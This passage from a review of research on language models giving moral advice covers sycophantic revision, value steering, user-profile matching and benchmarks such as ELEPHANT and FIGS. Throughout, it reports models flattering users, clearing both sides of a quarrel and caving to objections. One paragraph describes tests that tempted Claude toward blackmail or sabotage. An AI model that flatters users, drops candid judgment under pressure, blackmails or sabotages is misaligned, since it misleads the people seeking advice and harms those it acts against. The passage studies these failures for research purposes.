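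In a reversed version of the Saturday case, the chatbot first says, "Ask your friend before you take the shift." The user replies, "But I think you should always take paid work when it's offered." The chatbot answers, "Good idea. Take the shift." If agreement with the user's rule rises from −0.55 to 0.80, the revision gain is 1.35, the same as when the chatbot moved towards keeping the promise. The gains are equal because the metric compares the chatbot's answers only with the user's rule.

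Later researchers would call at least the second conversation sycophancy. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the user stating a belief, which describes the revise flow fairly well. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) ask a model whether an image shows something morally wrong, then dispute its verdict, and count every switch between definite verdicts as sycophantic. A chatbot that learned from MoralDial to revise its view, and did so after any objection, would have a sycophancy rate of 100% on that test.

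The comparison is somewhat unfair to MoralDial, because the user in the image test brings no new evidence, while MoralDial's user supplies a rule, and a good rule can be a reason to change one's mind. It is often a weak reason, though, because replying to "break the promise" with "you shouldn't break promises" mostly restates the disagreement.

Rabby and colleagues separately count the switches that correct an error. For example, a model might get 80 of 100 cases right at first. After the user objects, 20 of the 80 right answers become wrong and 15 of the 20 wrong ones become right. The sycophancy rate, which counts every switch, is 35/100 = 35%, the error introduction rate is 20/80 = 25%, and the error correction rate is 15/20 = 75%. Among the models they tested, those that corrected more errors also tended to introduce more. But the error rates require known correct answers, and the Saturday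 case doesn't have one. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) therefore object to tests that treat every change from a model's first answer as giving in to the user.

MoralDial filters out unpopular rules, so the users in its revise flow mostly appeal to principles that many people share, and the training data doesn't directly teach the chatbot to accept cruel ones. This protection is only partial, because a real user can still propose a cruel rule. Sun and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a user with an unsafe moral standpoint may "hack" the chatbot, since such rules lie outside its training data.

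The conflict between rewarding revision and penalising sycophancy looks fixable in principle, but not by adjusting a single score. The training data would need pairs of conversations that start the same way but differ in the user's objection. For example, the chatbot should revise its advice if the user mentions that the friend has already found another helper, but not if the user only repeats that the money is good. Someone would still have to decide which objections should change the chatbot's advice, and people will disagree about some of them.

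Example conversations can teach a model to defer to users even when deference isn't an explicit training goal. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks SmolLM3, a small open model, through its training. On open-ended advice questions, the model validated the user in 18.9% of replies before fine-tuning on example dialogues and 80.9% afterward. Later training on preference data lowered this to 75.6%. A model trained on thousands of examples that include "Sorry. I was wrong" will probably learn to respond that way too.

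### Teaching the steps between a case and a verdict

Newer work focuses more on the reasoning behind a verdict, partly because models trained on cases and labels often fail on new cases. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, trained a model to match situations to moral foundations and found that it was much less accurate on new examples than on its training examples. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to as many as 210,000 examples made no difference on Social Chemistry and only a small one on the Moral Integrity Corpus. By contrast, the same approach kept improving on a standard test of whether a film review is positive, until it was nearly perfect.

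They blame the gap between literal and implied meaning. "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" have almost no words in common, but the data labels both as violations of authority, so a model that generalises from similar wording has little to connect them.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, try to fill the gap by writing out the missing steps. (Pragmatics is the study of what people mean beyond their literal words.) The project's documentation, MoralMachine's *Moral Pragmatics in Language Models*, works through a case in which someone asks whether it's okay to ghost a person they have dated for a month. The reply is "Absolutely, just stop replying". The model should reason in this order:

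1. The reply recommends an action, cutting off contact without explanation.
2. The likely consequence is that the other person feels hurt and confused.
3. This bears on care and on authority, which here covers norms of respectful behaviour.
4. The action goes against both foundations.
5. The reply's attitude to the consequence is positive and dismissive.
6. The verdict is therefore "disagree", meaning that the reply is morally problematic.

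The researchers gave a DeepSeek model cases from the Moral Integrity Corpus, along with the crowd workers' verdicts, and asked it to explain each verdict step by step. They then trained three small models on these explanations. In the test, the small models had to reach the verdicts themselves.

When the small models also had to work out the foundations, they got 69% to 77% of verdicts right, with three verdicts to choose from. Models trained on ordinary step-by-step explanations, without the moral scheme, got 63% to 67%. The gain over models trained on verdicts alone is much larger, but some of those models scored as low as 8%, far below the 33% expected from guessing, which suggests a problem with that baseline, perhaps in its output format. The gain of six to twelve points over ordinary explanations is therefore the fairer estimate. The researchers did not test which steps matter.

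The training examples also came only from the 26% of cases on which all the annotators agreed, which excluded contested cases, as in ValueNet. Because the verdict came before the explanation, the examples show how to justify a given answer rather than how to reach one.

The same group's next project, *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), returns to revision. The model diagnoses what is wrong with a reply and then rewrites the offending part. It should object to a proposal to "donate a boat" so that immigrants can go home, even though no single word in it is abusive. Because the model revises based on its own diagnosis rather than a user's insistence, it avoids MoralDial's problem, but the user can't point out something the model has missed.

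Anthropic has applied a related idea to a much larger model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user asks for advice about a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking norms or evading oversight. Claude drafted and improved the user's request, then wrote a reply. Finally, it rewrote the reply after being shown the relevant part of Anthropic's written principles.

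After training on this advice, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved far better in tests that tempted it to blackmail or sabotage someone. Without the final rewrite, the rate of bad behaviour in those tests was 19%, and the researchers credit that step with a nineteenfold reduction. They also found that examples in which the assistant explained its ethical reasons worked better than examples in which it only behaved well. The experiment tested how Claude acts when it faces a dilemma itself, not whether it gives users better moral advice.

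### Rewarding the better argument

Another approach rewards the model for good arguments instead of using labelled verdicts. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in October 2026. They assumed that a model that argues well is more likely to judge well.

The training prompts came from 156 dilemmas in four nineteenth-century novels: *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic solver checked a formal version of each dilemma to confirm that the character could fulfil either duty but not both. Without this check, a model could earn its reward by proposing an easy compromise. Posing each dilemma from five ethical standpoints, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, produced 780 prompts.

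For each prompt, a small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments. The same model then acted as the judge and compared all 28 possible pairs, showing each pair in both orders. If the preferred argument changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie. From the results, the researchers estimated a strength *s* for each argument, using the formula

P(*i* beats *j*) = e^(*sᵢ*) / (e^(*sᵢ*) + ν e^(*sⱼ*)), where ν > 1 leaves room for ties.

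When two arguments are equally strong and ν = 1.5, each wins with probability 1/2.5 = 0.4, and they tie with probability 0.2. An argument's reward was its strength minus a penalty for being longer than its rivals. Training then made the model more likely to write arguments that scored above the average of the other seven.

The judge performed fairly well at the start. When it made the same choice after the order of a pair was swapped, that choice matched human preferences 78.5% of the time, but it left a third of the pairs undecided. In the model's own arguments, the judge most rewarded words like "must" and "should", and the model used them more and more over the course of training. The model also used "because" less often and "thus" more often.

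The researchers then tested the model on three outside benchmarks. MoralChoice presents a dilemma with two options, MORABLES tests whether the model can identify the moral of a fable, and ELEPHANT measures several ways a model can side with a user who wants advice.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
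| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Reply accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Correct moral chosen for a fable (five options) | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and more consistent, but it sided with the user about as often as before. A reply that accepts the framing works within the user's assumptions. For example, if the user asks how to word a message cancelling on a friend, the reply drafts the message without asking whether they should cancel. The drop on the fables is small but probably not sampling noise, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.8 to −1.5 points.

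The framing percentages need some care because the small model scored its own replies. A larger Gemma model flagged 54.3% of the replies from before training, while the small model flagged 5.2%. Both models flagged more replies after training, the larger one by 4.3 points, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the percentages.

Sun and colleagues wrote that self-consistency matters much more for a chatbot than never making mistakes. The DeepMind result is a good reason to doubt this. A developer who checked only whether the model's verdicts stayed the same after reordering would have concluded that its moral judgment had improved. And the model became more consistent only on the task it was rewarded for. When it judged other people's arguments, changing the order led to contradictory verdicts in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

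De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to use the easiest premise available, the one in the user's message. They did not test this directly, but one of their comparisons is consistent with it. When they put four chosen examples in the model's prompt instead of training it, its verdicts changed with the order in only 2.1% of the ambiguous dilemmas, and its moral sycophancy fell to 26.8%. But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of replies.

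These results come from one small model, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once. Two variants, one using invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, showed the same gain in consistency and slightly more sycophancy. No human rated the trained model's arguments. The solver can confirm that two duties conflict, but its encoding cannot express that one outweighs the other, for example that preventing serious harm matters more than keeping a promise. In this training, the only check on how the model weighed duties was the model's own judgment of which argument was better.

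## How can a model be made to judge by a particular user's values?

A developer can describe a user's values to a model and have it weigh two duties against each other by those values rather than by its own judgment. This is steerable pluralism applied to a single person. Researchers have tried several ways of doing it since 2023, but their tests differ too much to rank the methods by score.

### Telling the model what to value

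The simplest method is to put a sentence about values at the top of the prompt. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 a standard 30-question survey of moral foundations and looked for the sentence that most raised its score on each of the five original foundations. "You do not like to cause harm" worked best for care, and "You would sacrifice yourself for your country" worked best for loyalty. Oddly, the best sentence for sanctity was "You believe that some people are more important than others".

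They then used the same sentences in conversations where the model was asked to donate to the charity Save the Children. If the model agreed, it chose one of five amounts from $10 to $250. Over 20 conversations per sentence, it gave an average of $145 with the loyalty sentence and $88 with the care sentence, which is 39% less.

The model gave $93 with no moral sentence, so the care sentence changed little and almost all of the gap comes from the loyalty sentence. The loyalty sentence also mentions sacrifice, which may encourage giving regardless of its effect on loyalty.

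GPT-3 is obsolete, but later models don't start from a neutral position either. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) tested models from most major providers. The models relied on different moral foundations from one another and from a nationally representative human sample, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. Prompting two models with the same sentence may therefore leave them with quite different moral positions.

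### Letting the user choose from a menu

*ComVas* (Padhi, Dognin and colleagues, 2024) lets users select one or more values from care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity when they ask a question. The system uses five versions of one open model, each trained to reflect a single value, with a classifier for that value as the reward model. Another model combines the five versions' answers according to the user's selection. The screen also shows the separate answers so the user can compare them.

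In the researchers' example, a user's girlfriend has threatened to kill herself if the user breaks up with her, and the user selects care and fairness. The care version replied that people should always take such threats seriously. The fairness version suggested a therapist or mediator. The combined answer kept that suggestion and advised respecting the girlfriend's right to make decisions about her own life, but it left out the advice to take the threat seriously. The user therefore got a less caring answer than the care version alone would have given, despite having selected care.

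The evaluation would not have detected this. Padhi and colleagues measured how many words each system's answers shared with human answers in the Moral Integrity Corpus, and ComVas scored highest of the five systems. But answers that give opposite advice can share most of their words, as "You should keep your promise" and "You should break your promise" do.

### Choosing the reply nearest a profile

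*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a target profile with a number from 0 to 1 for each foundation to show how much each value matters, which a menu selection can't do. In its method, called few-shot comparative regression, the language model only scores the candidate replies, and a fixed formula then selects one.

The scale comes from the labels in the Moral Integrity Corpus. For loyalty, say, an annotator's label counts as +1 if the reply agrees with a rule about loyalty, −1 if it disagrees with one, and 0 otherwise. The researchers add up the three annotators' numbers and rescale the total:

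score = (sum + 3) / 6.

If two annotators say a reply agrees with a loyalty rule, and the third wrote a rule about something else, the sum is 2 and the score is 5/6, or 0.83.

To score new replies, the model reads a definition of the foundation and five similar cases with their known scores, which serve as a marking guide. It sees all the candidate replies together, writes a short reason and then gives each one a score. After repeating this for every foundation, the program calculates how far each reply lies from the target profile,

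distance = √ Σ (score − target)²,

and picks the nearest.

In the Saturday case, suppose the mountain-rescue volunteer's target is 1.0 for loyalty and 0.5 for authority, while another user's is 0.4 for loyalty and 0.9 for authority. The scores in this table are invented.

| Reply | Loyalty | Authority | Distance from the volunteer | Distance from the other user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep your promise and help your friend." | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
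| "Take the shift. Your boss needs cover." | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.14 |

For the volunteer, the first distance is √((0.9 − 1.0)² + (0.4 − 0.5)²) ≈ 0.14, so the program picks the reply about the promise. The other user gets the reply about the shift. The model only has to score each reply once, because the program can compare the same scores with any number of profiles.

On this scale, though, a score of 0 means that a reply goes against a foundation, so a target of 0 for authority favours advice to defy the boss. But someone who doesn't care much about authority probably wants advice that ignores it. Adams and colleagues suggest that future work give each foundation a separate weight, which would help.

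The test had 336 questions, and the correct choice for each was the reply whose human labels were closest to the target. The method got 55% to 59% right, depending on the model and settings. Describing the target in words and letting the model choose got about 50% to 55% right, and random picking would get about half. Switching to a much larger model raised the method's accuracy only from 58.1% to 58.9%. On a companion test, where replies were labelled for qualities such as helpfulness and wordiness, the same switch raised accuracy from 59.0% to 68.4%.

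The moral labels are probably part of the problem. Each annotator wrote their own rule, so a reply gets a loyalty score only if one of them thought of a rule about loyalty. The targets were also arbitrary combinations of numbers, some of which may not match any real person's values.

### Training a model to reason from a perspective

In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) changed the model itself. Their main test uses the situations and values from *Value Kaleidoscope*. The model receives a situation, such as "stealing food to feed orphans", and a consideration, such as the right to life and wellbeing. It must classify the consideration as supporting the act, opposing it or doing neither.

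The table compares the methods tested on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The last column shows how often a second model, given only the situation and the reasoning, reached the same answer.

| Method | Correct answers | Reasoning leads to the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning, with no training | 62.4% | 77.1% |
| Training on answers alone | 77.1% | n/a |
| Training on reasoning from GPT-4.1 Mini | 76.9% | 89.6% |
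| Training on the dataset's own explanations | 78.7% | 82.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 77.3% |

In the reinforcement learning, the model made several attempts at each case. Each attempt scored 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. This method matched the other kinds of training with 10% to 20% of the training examples, and the trained model beat the much larger GPT-4.1, which got 76.5% without such training.

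GPT-4 wrote the dataset's explanations and the labels that count as correct, although Zhang and colleagues describe the explanations as human-written. The 81.1% therefore measures agreement with GPT-4 about what a value implies, and people who hold that value strongly may apply it differently.

The reasoning of the most accurate model was also among the hardest to connect to its answers. In the 20 mismatched cases the researchers read, the reasoning always considered several sides, with phrases such as "on the other hand". They suspect that the second model couldn't identify which side the reasoning favored. This seems plausible, but a user who reads the reasoning to understand the verdict would have the same difficulty.

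### Turning a value up or down

People hold the same value with different strengths. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tell a model to answer as someone who strongly rejects a value (−2), slightly rejects it (−1), slightly holds it (+1) or strongly holds it (+2).

They then measure how strongly the reply expresses the value. A model judge ranks the reply among five reference texts of known strength, then repeats this with other reference texts. A statistical model turns the rankings into a score from −10 to 10. Ranking is more reliable than asking for a score directly. When several models scored the same texts directly, they disagreed 48% of the time on whether a text supported or opposed the value, compared with 29% when they used rankings.

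The steering gain is the change from the model's ordinary reply:

Δ = s_steered − s_default.

A large change in score doesn't mean that the model has reached the requested setting. Suppose a chatbot's ordinary reply about the Saturday promise scores 4 for loyalty. When the chatbot is set to +2, its reply scores 7, a gain of 3. When it is set to −2, its reply scores 1, a gain of −3, but that reply still leans towards loyalty even though the instruction was to reject it strongly.

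Kim and colleagues tested ten models on 32 values. Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 shifted least when steered, and replies stayed close to the default on benevolence even at −2. GPT-4.1, gpt-oss, Qwen3 and Mistral 3.1 shifted moderately. Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 shifted most, in both directions. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the ranking is more useful as evidence of how widely models can differ than as a guide to today's products. Weak steering may serve a user with unusual priorities badly, but it is not always a defect, because a model that becomes callous on request is a worse problem.

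Values also interfere with each other. The effects of two similar values roughly added up, but when two values were opposed, the models tended to follow one and neglect the other. When the researchers set five values at once, to +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2, the one at +2 largely determined the reply. Conformity could even fall when it was set to +1. This matters a lot for moral advice, because the Saturday case is hard precisely when a user has to weigh several relevant values.

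### Giving the model less of the profile

One response to such conflicts is to describe the user in more detail. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) does this with a prompt that lists 60 weighted values. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) instead give the model only the values relevant to the question.

Their profiles come from 959 Americans who filled in a 57-item questionnaire covering 19 values. Each value gets a number, *u*, which is positive if it matters more to the person than their average value does. A model then rates each value's relevance to the question, *r*, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The program multiplies *u* by *r* and puts the two values with the highest products in the prompt. It also names up to two relevant values that the person ranks low.

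Suppose a user's numbers are 1.5 for tradition, 1.2 for caring about friends and 0.8 for achievement. Tradition has nothing to do with the Saturday shift, so its result is 1.5 × 0 = 0. Caring about friends gets 1.2 × 1 = 1.2 and achievement gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the prompt mentions those two values and leaves out tradition, the user's top value.

The researchers measured how closely the replies' ranking of the relevant values matched the user's, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 0.13 when the model had no information about the user, 0.29 with the full profile and 0.37 with the selected values. Adding a small trained component for each value raised it to 0.52, but a model judge rated the logic of those replies 3.4 out of 5, down from 4.0.

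Human readers saw a much smaller difference, rating the presence of the selected values at 4.62 out of 6 in the personalised replies and 4.44 in the ordinary ones. Those personalised replies came from the prompt alone, without the trained component. The match was worst for users who most valued power, status or achievement, probably because these values conflict with the model's cautious, prosocial defaults.

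These tests all score single replies. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) examined ten-turn conversations between an assistant model and a simulated user, each of which could be instructed to promote one of two opposing values, such as self-direction and security. When the two were instructed to promote opposing values, the one the assistant already favoured prevailed in 39 of 48 comparisons, whichever side was promoting it.

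A value that prevailed in the assistant's first reply could still fade in later ones. In one set of conversations, the Qwen3 assistant had instructions to promote self-direction, which it already favoured, while the user pressed for security. A measure of its leaning, taken from its internal activity, dropped from 2.10 after the first reply to between 0.1 and 0.4 after the second, and stayed there. Adjusting the internal activity directly made the steering last longer but sometimes made the assistant repeat itself, another problem that a test of a single reply would have missed.

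### Can a model learn someone's values from their past choices?

Few users will fill in a 57-item questionnaire, but many leave a record of decisions. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can use such a record. Their data came from 132 people who had each chosen 40 times which of two patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions gave only the patients' ages, how much they drank and how many dependents they had.

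For each person, the researchers showed a language model 20 of the choices and asked it to predict the other 20 as if it were that person. For comparison, they fitted two simple programs to the same 20 choices. One was a decision tree, which sorts cases with a few yes-or-no questions such as "Is patient A under 40?", and the other was a small neural network. The table gives the share of correct predictions for four of the eight language models and both simple programs.

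| Predictor | Without the person's choices | With 20 choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Decision tree | n/a | 76.6% |
| Small neural network | n/a | 82.4% |

Four of the eight language models improved with the examples and four got worse. The simple programs did far better, so 20 choices contain enough information to predict the rest fairly well, but the language models didn't extract it from the prompt. When people could also choose to flip a coin, the language models got 43% to 54% right, compared with 71% for the decision tree and 76% for the neural network.

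This setting favours simple programs because every case consists of the same three facts. A decision tree can't interpret a written message, such as one about a friend, a van and a double-paid shift. A developer could combine the approaches by having a language model score each case on values such as loyalty and fairness, then fitting a simple program to those scores. The poor results of Adams and colleagues suggest that the scoring would be the weak point. Current language models may do better than the ones tested, which date from 2024 and 2025.

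A model can predict a person's choices well without knowing much about that person. In another experiment, Dickerson and colleagues pooled 30 choices from each of the 132 people and trained language models on them, without identifying in the prompt who had made each choice. Qwen3 14B then predicted 76.7% of the remaining choices correctly, up from 58.0%. This is about as accurate as the decision trees fitted to each person, though the test choices were not the same.

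Much of these people's predictability therefore came from preferences they shared, such as favouring younger patients. The small neural network was 76.6% accurate when trained on everyone's choices and 82.4% accurate when fitted to each individual, so individual fitting may have added about six percentage points. It did not improve the decision tree's accuracy. A service could report 77% accuracy in predicting its users' moral choices with a model that captures very little about any individual user.

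### Does matching a profile mean matching a person?

Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that demographic facts did little to fill the gaps in a user's profile. When they gave the model each user's age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation, its match with the user's values was 0.133, compared with 0.131 when they gave it no information.

Group labels can still change a model's verdicts. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), models judged moral dilemmas while playing assigned characters. "Authoritarian-right" characters gave the harshest verdicts, and "libertarian-left" ones were more lenient. Age and country affected the verdicts less than ideology and personality did. A model that relied on such labels would give a conservative user harsh verdicts even if that user were forgiving.

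Telling a model that it belongs to a group may not make its answers more like that group's. When Abdulhai and colleagues told GPT-3 "You are politically conservative", its questionnaire answers were less like those of real conservatives than when it had no label. It gave fairness too little weight, and the researchers suspect that it had learned "a sort of caricature" of conservatism from its training data.

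Wu and Bodhwani propose a check that would catch this. It compares the model's distance from the real group before and after steering:

Δ = D(default, people) − D(steered, people).

Suppose 70% of a group would keep the Saturday promise. A model answers "keep it" 90% of the time by default and 20% of the time when given the group's label. The answers moved 70 points in the right direction, but the gap between the model and the group grew from 20 points to 50, so Δ is −30. This shift would score as strong steering on VALUEFLOW's steering gain, because that metric compares the model only with its own default.

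A model can also predict a user's verdict correctly but get the reasons wrong. Suppose two users think the Saturday promise should come before the shift. One believes friends should help each other, while the other feels obliged because the friend helped with their own move. A profile fitted to their verdicts could be identical for both users and still predict each verdict correctly. But if the next friend who needs help has never helped anyone move, the first user will still go, while the second may take the shift. Distinguishing the two users requires either asking about their reasons or having a record that includes a case like the second one.

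## How often do models take the user's side in a moral conflict?

A chatbot can infer whose side the user is on without a profile, because people who describe a quarrel and ask who was wrong usually tell it from their own side. The most direct test of whether models favour the teller presents the same conflict from each party's side. On that test, models released between 2024 and 2026 cleared both parties in 15% to 82% of cases. This range partly reflects real differences between models, but it also depends on how people access the model and what the test counts.

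### Saving the user's face

The paired test is part of the ELEPHANT benchmark (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of "face", the image of themselves that people want to present to others. A reply can protect the user's face by affirming them or by not challenging them, and the benchmark measures four ways of doing this too much.

| Measure | What it counts | Example from the Saturday case | Models | People |
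|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | The reply reassures the user about their feelings or views | "It's understandable that you want the extra money." | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | The reply hedges or hints instead of giving clear guidance | "You might consider talking to your friend." | 84% | 21% |
| Framing | The reply accepts the user's assumptions | It drafts the message cancelling on the friend | 88% | 60% |
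| Moral sycophancy | The model clears whichever party is asking | It clears the user, then clears the friend | 48% | n/a |

The first three rows come from 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, averaged over 11 models. GPT-4o acted as the model judge and gave each reply a yes or no on each measure. Its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators at least 83% of the time. A model's score is then

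score = model's rate − people's rate,

so the average validation score is 72 − 22 = 50 points, and a score of zero means that the model validates as often as people do.

On 2,000 AITA posts where the forum blamed the poster, the models protected the poster's self-image 46 percentage points more often than people did, nearly the same as the 47-point gap on the advice questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the exception, validating these posters about as often as the human commenters did and accepting their framing 21 points less often.

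The human replies to these posts are the forum's top-voted comments. These can be blunt, so a tactful adviser would score above zero compared with them, even without flattering anyone.

### Telling the story from both sides

A model that clears someone the forum blamed may simply have different norms from the forum. The paired test avoids this problem by comparing the model with itself. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts in which the forum had cleared the poster and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other party's side. The tested model had to answer either YTA or NTA. Its moral sycophancy score is the share of pairs in which it answers NTA both times.

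In one pair, a daughter refuses to help her mother, who has told the daughter she knows nothing. In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to call her daughter young and stupid. Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the mother, while GPT-4o cleared both.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest scores, at 15%, followed by GPT-5 at 22% and GPT-4o at 40%. Llama 3 8B had the highest, at 68%. When GPT-5 replied in its own words, however, it accepted both parties' framing in 81% of pairs, which makes its low score less reassuring.

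*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an early preprint from the same project, uses a different set of five measures. Its eight models cleared 42% of the posters whom the forum had blamed, a figure that is easy to confuse with the 48%. The 42% measures disagreement with the forum, so it can't separate sycophancy from a difference in norms.

The paired score also has a weakness, because a model can do badly on it without adapting to anyone. A model that ignored the story and answered NTA at random 80% of the time would clear both parties in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs, which is a worse score than GPT-4o's. One that answered NTA 69% of the time would match the 48% average.

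The remaining pairs would help to identify such a model. It blames exactly one party in 32% of pairs, and in half of those it blames the wrong one. A model that follows the story but favours the asker should rarely blame only the wrong party, so reporting how often each model does this would make the score much easier to interpret.

The forced choice also matters, because a model can only give a no-fault verdict by answering NTA twice. Cheng and colleagues assume that people would back only one side, but they give no human rate for comparison. Readers who each saw only one party's account might also clear both parties fairly often.

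In another experiment, the researchers rewrote the posts in the third person, so that neither party was the user. GPT-4o's score fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 67% to 68%. Most of the effect in these two models therefore seems to come from the one-sided account rather than from a tendency to flatter the user, and the two problems may need different remedies.

Rewriting the posts also introduces error. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week course project, Wang found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate of moral sycophancy by 13 percentage points. The remaining rate was still substantial, but this is a large correction for a score that researchers use to rank models.

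### Does warmth count against a model?

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to the other three measures. They argue that these measures record whether a reply sounds warm, hedged or agreeable, but don't assess whether that tone is appropriate.

In one experiment, a model wrote two equally warm replies to each of 50 prompts from ELEPHANT. One reply reached the conclusion that the facts supported, and the other praised the user and agreed. In one prompt, new parents ask whether they are wrong to stop the grandparents, who refused flu shots, from holding the baby, while giving priority to relatives who at least tried to get vaccinated. Both replies sympathise about flu season, but one tells the parents to apply the same rule to everyone, and the other tells them that their instincts are spot-on. ELEPHANT's validation measure flagged all of the sound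 replies and 96% of the flattering ones, so it couldn't tell them apart.

A second experiment also varied the style. The table shows how often each measure flagged four of the six kinds of reply.

| Kind of reply | ELEPHANT validation | ELEPHANT framing | FIGS sycophancy judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and sound | 94% | 70% | 6% |
| Cold and sound | 8% | 76% | 10% |
| Sound, and works within the user's goal | 42% | 96% | 10% |
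| Flattering | 100% | 96% | 82% |

The framing column is the most worrying for ELEPHANT, because framing is supposed to measure substance and not tone, yet it flagged most of the replies in every row. In the first experiment, it flagged only 10% of the warm, sound replies, so it is also sensitive to details of how a reply is written.

Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote 200 deliberately cold replies full of commands. ELEPHANT's validation measure flagged 2.5% of them, and its framing measure flagged 19%. The FIGS judge marked 56.5% as failing to respond properly to what the user had shared, such as grief over a sudden death.

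They say such replies would score close to ELEPHANT's ideal, which isn't quite fair. ELEPHANT subtracts the human rate of 22%, so a model that validated only 2.5% of advice-seekers would score about −20 points, and Cheng and colleagues treat zero as the ideal. But this baseline is suitable only if the people in the comparison were as warm as a good adviser should be, and a counsellor might reasonably reassure more than 22% of advice-seekers.

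The objection doesn't apply to the paired moral test, which Pulipaka and colleagues leave out. A model can be kind to both the mother and the daughter and still blame only one of them. This makes the paired score the most useful of ELEPHANT's four measures for moral conflicts, despite its problems.

The FIGS benchmark scores warmth and sycophancy separately, in conversations where a simulated user keeps pressing over five messages. Among eight models from 2026, the share of scenarios with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. Grok, however, had by far the most failures of warmth. The researchers built two versions of each scenario and preferred one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had already failed, so these rates don't measure how often failures happen in ordinary use. The scenarios also cover topics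 such as finance and science, although failures were most common in those about family and friends.

Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the model's first reply. ELEPHANT scores only the first reply, so it would miss most failures of this kind.

### Judging a stranger and answering the user

If a model withholds criticism to please the user, it should judge the same act more harshly when someone else did it. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested this in August 2026 with 200 AITA posts and seven models. They asked each model to comment on "the narrator's actions", using five versions of the instruction, and took the majority verdict. They then sent the same post as an ordinary user message with no instruction.

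In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as a jerk from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the other jurors to convict. When asked to evaluate the narrator, a model called this highly unethical. When the post was presented as the user's own story, the model remarked on how surprising and intense the experience must have been and added only a mild note about impartiality.

When replying to the user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cleared the narrator in 27.7% of the posts where it had initially blamed them, compared with 40.6% for GPT-5 and 46.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. The models rarely switched from clearing the narrator to blaming them, but they had few opportunities to do so. Claude initially blamed the narrator in 94% of posts, so it could become harsher in only 12.

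Telling the model about the user's mood softened its judgments further. A note that the user had been lonely lately raised the share of narrators it cleared by an average of 12.9 percentage points, and a note about distress raised it by 10.3. A note about joy raised it by 7.8, so part of the effect may come from mentioning any emotion. A service that stores notes about a user's low moods could therefore make its chatbot less candid about the same quarrel.

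However, the comparison changes two things. The first prompt is about a stranger and includes an instruction to evaluate, while the second is about the user and adds no instruction to the post. Prompt experiments by van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the missing instruction has a large effect. Their posts were always in the first person. When the models had to choose a verdict, they blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases. When they received only the post, this fell to 9.2%, and 21% of the replies gave no verdict that the researchers could classify.

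Some of the "private" criticism that Li and colleagues found may therefore disappear because nobody asked for it, rather than because the user is listening. A better test would give the model the same instruction both times and change only whose actions are described. The distinction matters little in practice for ordinary users, since few of them write evaluation instructions, but anyone who wants a franker answer could try asking for a verdict.

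### Does it help to plead innocence?

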